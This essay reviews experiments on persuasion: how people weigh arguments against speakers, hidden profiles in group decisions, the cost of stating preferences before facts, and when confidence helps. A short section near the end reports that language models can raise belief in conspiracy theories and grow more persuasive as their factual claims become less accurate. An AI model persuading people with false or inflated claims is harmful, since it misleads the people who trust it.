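Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played recordings to 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each recording argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. The experimenters varied three things:

- **The stake.** Half the students heard that the university might make such changes the following year. The others heard that any changes would come in ten years, long after they had left.
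- **The speaker.** The argument supposedly came either from a class at a local high school or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor.
- **The arguments.** The strong version gave statistics, such as evidence that these exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

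The table shows how much the students favoured the exam afterwards, in standard units. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

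Among students who might have to take the exam, scores averaged 1.1 higher with strong arguments than with weak ones, but only 0.1 higher when the speaker was the commission rather than the school class. Among the other students, the differences were 0.3 for the arguments and 0.7 for the speaker.

The students with a stake behaved roughly as Yudkowsky recommends. When they heard a strong argument, they hardly cared whether it came from a commission or a school class. The other students may have been sensible too, since it takes effort to assess eight arguments about an exam they would never sit, and a national commission probably knows more about exams than a school class.

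The result depends on how much the arguments and speakers differed, so the experiment doesn't show that arguments generally matter more than speakers to people with a stake. On an 11-point scale, students rated the strong arguments 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5, but they rated the commission's qualifications 6.8 and the school class's 5.7. A larger difference in the speakers' qualifications might have mattered to everyone, including students with a stake.

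Students also rated the speaker as more qualified after strong arguments (7.6) than after weak ones (4.9). The arguments changed these ratings more than the speaker's supposed identity did. This is reasonable, since a good argument is some evidence that the speaker is competent. But it means you can't neatly divide listeners into those who judge arguments and those who judge speakers.

Chaiken (1980) had already found a similar pattern. People with a stake were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked the speaker. People without a stake were more persuaded by a likeable speaker, and the number of arguments made no difference. Petty and colleagues pointed out that you can notice that someone has a lot of arguments without thinking about any of them, so they varied the quality of the arguments and kept the number the same.

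Later results are less consistent. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* says that studies of whether a personal stake makes people judge arguments without bias have had "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that a stake has this effect only when people have few existing ideas about the topic, and its two experiments gave some support to that. The effect may therefore be easier to find with a proposal for a new exam than with a topic like abortion, where a stake might make people examine arguments more closely without making them any fairer.

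### Combining the speaker and the evidence

According to probability theory, you should consider the speaker and the evidence together, because evidence should change your mind less if you don't trust the person reporting it. Suppose you think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a speaker says she has found evidence for it. If she is reliable, she reports what she found. If she is unreliable, there is a 50% chance she would say this whether or not the claim is true. The table shows how likely you should think the claim is after hearing her.

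| Chance that she is reliable | Weak evidence (found 60% of the time if the claim is true, 40% if false) | Strong evidence (90% if true, 10% if false) | Conclusive evidence (100% if true, never if false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 86% | 95% |
| 20% | 52% | 58% | 60% |

Strong evidence raises your confidence in a speaker's claim by 27 percentage points more than weak evidence does if you mostly trust her, but by only 6 points more if you mostly don't. In the second case, even conclusive evidence can't raise your confidence above 60%, because she may have made it up.

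Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short conversations. In one, Dave says that a drug is safe because either one or fifty experiments found no side effects. He says he read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced Dave's listener should be. They gave higher ratings to the journal and to the fifty experiments, and the number of experiments mattered more when Dave had read about them in the journal. This experiment varied the reliability of Dave's source, not of Dave himself, but the same reasoning applies to both.

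In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink would give them more energy, before and after reading a message from a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The message cited scientific tests, quoted praise from athletes, or merely said that the bubbles made the writers tingle. The athletes' praise changed people's beliefs significantly more when it came from the watchdog than from the email. For the scientific tests and the tingling bubbles, the source made no significant difference.

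These results suggest that people don't just add a fixed bonus for a reliable speaker. But they don't show that people combine the speaker's reliability and the argument's strength correctly, because Hahn and colleagues tested only whether the effect of one depended on the other. Their theory could have fit many other results, since it allows a reliable speaker to make the difference between two arguments larger or smaller, depending on how convincing the arguments are. The second experiment also had only 20 people in each group.

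Hahn and colleagues mention another case in which the same words can mean different things from different speakers. If a reference letter for a university applicant says only that James is punctual and polite, you may think less of him than before you read it, because you assume that a referee who knew his work would have mentioned his ability if she could. The same remark from someone who had never seen his work should lower your opinion of him less. Participants' judgements in a related experiment followed this pattern, so people can take account of what a speaker leaves out.

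### Hidden profiles

Members of a group often know different things, so together they could make a better choice than any of them could alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining facts were neutral. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose A.

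In other groups, the experimenters divided up the facts so that A looked worse than he was. In one version, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. They also read all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the members still had all the facts. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the members can find the best option only by combining what they know. Of the 38 groups with divided information, 18% chose A, although the experimenters had warned members that others in their group might know things they didn't.

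The problem shows up if each good fact adds one point and each bad fact subtracts one. On all the facts, A scores 4 and B scores 0, but on the facts each member sees, A scores −2 and B scores 3. If the four members add up their scores, A gets −8 and B gets 12. A's total counts each of his bad points four times and each of his good points only once. The members' agreement on B is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes mostly from the same few facts.

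Discussion could correct this, but facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus thought that people also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After discussion, members of these groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already known, but not significantly more of his bad ones. All seven groups that chose A happened to include at least two people who had preferred him from the start.

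Other researchers have found the same failure in different settings. Groups still failed to solve hidden profiles when Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) gave all members the same goal and paid them for choosing well. Schulz-Hardt (2012) says that medical teams making diagnoses also have trouble with hidden profiles, and that groups rate information as more important and more credible when everyone already has it.

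Researchers disagree about how much it harms a group's decisions to dwell on what everyone already knows. In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts they all had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts that just one member had. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, similarly conclude that the main problem is that groups exchange too little information, not that they favour shared facts. On this view, groups can repeat what everyone knows as long as they also discuss what only some members know.

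### Hearing opinions first

Groups can choose badly even when their members share every fact. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) first tested people individually in simulated discussions. Participants read some facts about several job candidates, and some then saw what they believed were the other group members' preferences. Everyone then received all the facts the other members had. Those who had seen the preferences were less likely to find the best candidate.

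The participants had all the important facts in front of them, so they can't have failed because nobody mentioned those facts. A memory test suggested that they paid less attention to the facts once they knew what the others thought. Learning the others' preferences led to worse choices even when one of the others favoured the right candidate. Jarrett (2010), in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that a final experiment with 60 groups of three who met face to face had the same result. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin with people stating their preferences.

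This counts against opening a conversation by comparing credences. Ideal reasoners could do so without harm because they would pay just as much attention to the evidence afterwards, but real people may do better to first describe what they have seen.

The result needn't conflict with the finding that disagreement helps groups solve hidden profiles, because members can disagree without announcing their preferences at the start. If a group has to hear everyone's opinion, it can hear everyone's facts first.

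Stating a bare opinion may also affect what people think of you. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo gave 238 American adults numbers showing how strongly various characters believed claims about science, religion, politics or morality, but not why. How much participants felt they disagreed with a character depended on how far apart their views were and on how extreme the participant's own view was. These factors also helped to predict whether participants thought the character biased, cold or incompetent. The experiment shows that people readily judge someone knowing only how strongly they believe a claim, but it didn't test whether hearing reasons would have softened these judgements.

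### When the right answer spreads

Groups do much better than individuals at some puzzles, such as this one. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say you can't tell because you don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

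Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this puzzle to 215 people online and then showed each of them an argument against their answer. The arguments came from earlier participants and gave no sign of how confident those participants were. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds, and nearly all of them could then explain the right one. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle changed their answer. People who were very confident of the wrong answer were no less likely to give it up than people who were unsure.

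People responded to more than the argument's style. In another version, the experimenters asked whether a married person was looking at another married person, which made "can't tell" the right answer. They then showed people the same argument for "yes" and one for "can't tell". Only one of the 26 people who had the right answer abandoned it.

Trouche and colleagues also gave the original puzzle to Swiss students, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which at least one member had solved the puzzle beforehand adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single member persuaded everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. When students later tackled two similar puzzles alone, 39% solved both, which suggests that many of them had understood the reasoning and hadn't merely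 deferred to someone.

The experimenters left out one group in which a member had the right answer but didn't prevail. That group argued that someone might be neither married nor unmarried, for example if they were widowed. Leaving it out was fair, because the group had understood the logic, but the perfect record depends on that exclusion.

Confidence mattered more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer all 24 times it was right and 7 of the 12 times it was wrong. In another study, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes didn't mention it because they weren't sure of it.

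Trouche and colleagues suggest that some people in such studies may have picked the right option by luck, so they had no good argument to offer. The researchers therefore counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. They also deliberately chose problems where arguments were likely to matter most. Their results show that people can recognise a good argument and ignore confidence, but not how often they do so in ordinary discussions.

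*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, provides stronger evidence that the arguments themselves change people's minds. In large groups, the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A right answer that looks wrong needs an argument, because people who see only the answer learn only that somebody disagrees with them.

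### When there is no argument to give

Confidence can be more useful when people have nothing else to exchange. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people which of two brief displays contained a slightly stronger visual pattern. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed, they talked and chose an answer together. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better together than their better member did alone, but pairs with very different eyesight did worse than their better member.

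The pairs could say anything they liked, but the results fit a model in which they exchange only their confidence. If s₁ and s₂ measure how well each person can see the difference, the model predicts that together they will achieve

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two people who each score 1 will score about 1.41 together. If one scores 1 and the other 0.3, they will score only 0.92 together. A pair that confers does worse than its stronger member would alone whenever the weaker member scores less than about 41% of what the stronger one does. Pairs give equal weight to equal confidence from either member, although the stronger member's confidence is a better guide.

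The difference between these experiments depends mainly on what people have to share, and on whether their opinions rest on separate evidence.

| Task | Can one person show the others the right answer? | Do people's first opinions rest on separate evidence? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle about Linda | Yes, in a few sentences | No, they have all read the same puzzle | Giving arguments |
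| A hidden profile | Only by combining everyone's facts | Only partly, because they share many facts | Giving facts before preferences |
| Faint visual patterns | No | Yes, each has had a separate look | Giving confidence, if they see about equally well |

Four people who tell you that the answer to the puzzle is "can't tell" have probably all made the same mistake, but four people with good eyesight who separately say they saw the pattern in the first display are probably right. The visual task resembles two people tossing a coin separately and combining their credences.

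Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, studied people's tendency to overrate information that supports the option they already prefer. The tendency was weaker on more demonstrable tasks, where it is easier to show that an answer is right, but only when people hadn't learned what the other group members preferred. So even when an answer can be proved, people may judge information better if they hear the reasons before they learn what others prefer.

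According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion improves performance when people want the same outcome but disagree about something. The groups that worked on the Linda puzzle met both conditions. Two people negotiating over money disagree but want different outcomes, so they have less reason to admit that the other has made a good point.

### When a machine argues

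Language models let researchers test how people respond to factual arguments from a speaker with no obvious stake in the answer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), more than 2,000 Americans explained to a language model why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the model answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a 2025 follow-up, Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. This made no significant difference to the effect, so the messages seem to have worked regardless of who people thought was sending them. But in a 2026 study, Costello and colleagues found that a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory could raise people's belief about as much as one arguing against it could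 lower it.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people on hundreds of political issues. The models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People were responding to what looked like support, and they couldn't check it all during a short conversation. As with Chaiken's six arguments, a long list of factual claims can impress people who haven't examined any of them.

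### What people do and what they should do

None of these experiments can show how much weight a speaker's belief deserves. If everyone in the energy drink experiment had trusted the circular email as much as the watchdog, we would conclude that they were gullible, not that circular emails are reliable. An experimenter needs a standard from outside the experiment to judge whether people weigh something well or badly. That standard is logic in the puzzle about Linda, but it is less certain in the hidden profile. Stasser and Titus called A the best candidate because other students had rated more of his qualities as desirable, and they said they didn't mean he was the correct choice.

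It can also be hard to tell whether someone has met the standard. In a classic type of experiment, a psychologist draws coloured chips from a bag, and participants estimate how likely the bag is to be mostly red. Suppose the bag is equally likely to be 80% red or 20% red, and the first chip is red. By probability theory, you should now be 80% sure that the bag is mostly red. People usually change their estimates less than this, so psychologists have called them too conservative.

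But Hahn and colleagues point out that the participants may not have fully trusted the psychologist. If you think there is a 50% chance that she fixed the draw, so that a red chip is equally likely whichever bag it is, you should be only 65% sure. A participant who gave that answer would seem to have underrated the evidence, even though they had sensibly allowed for the speaker's possible unreliability. Their suspicion would often have been justified, because experimenters typically decided in advance which chips to draw.
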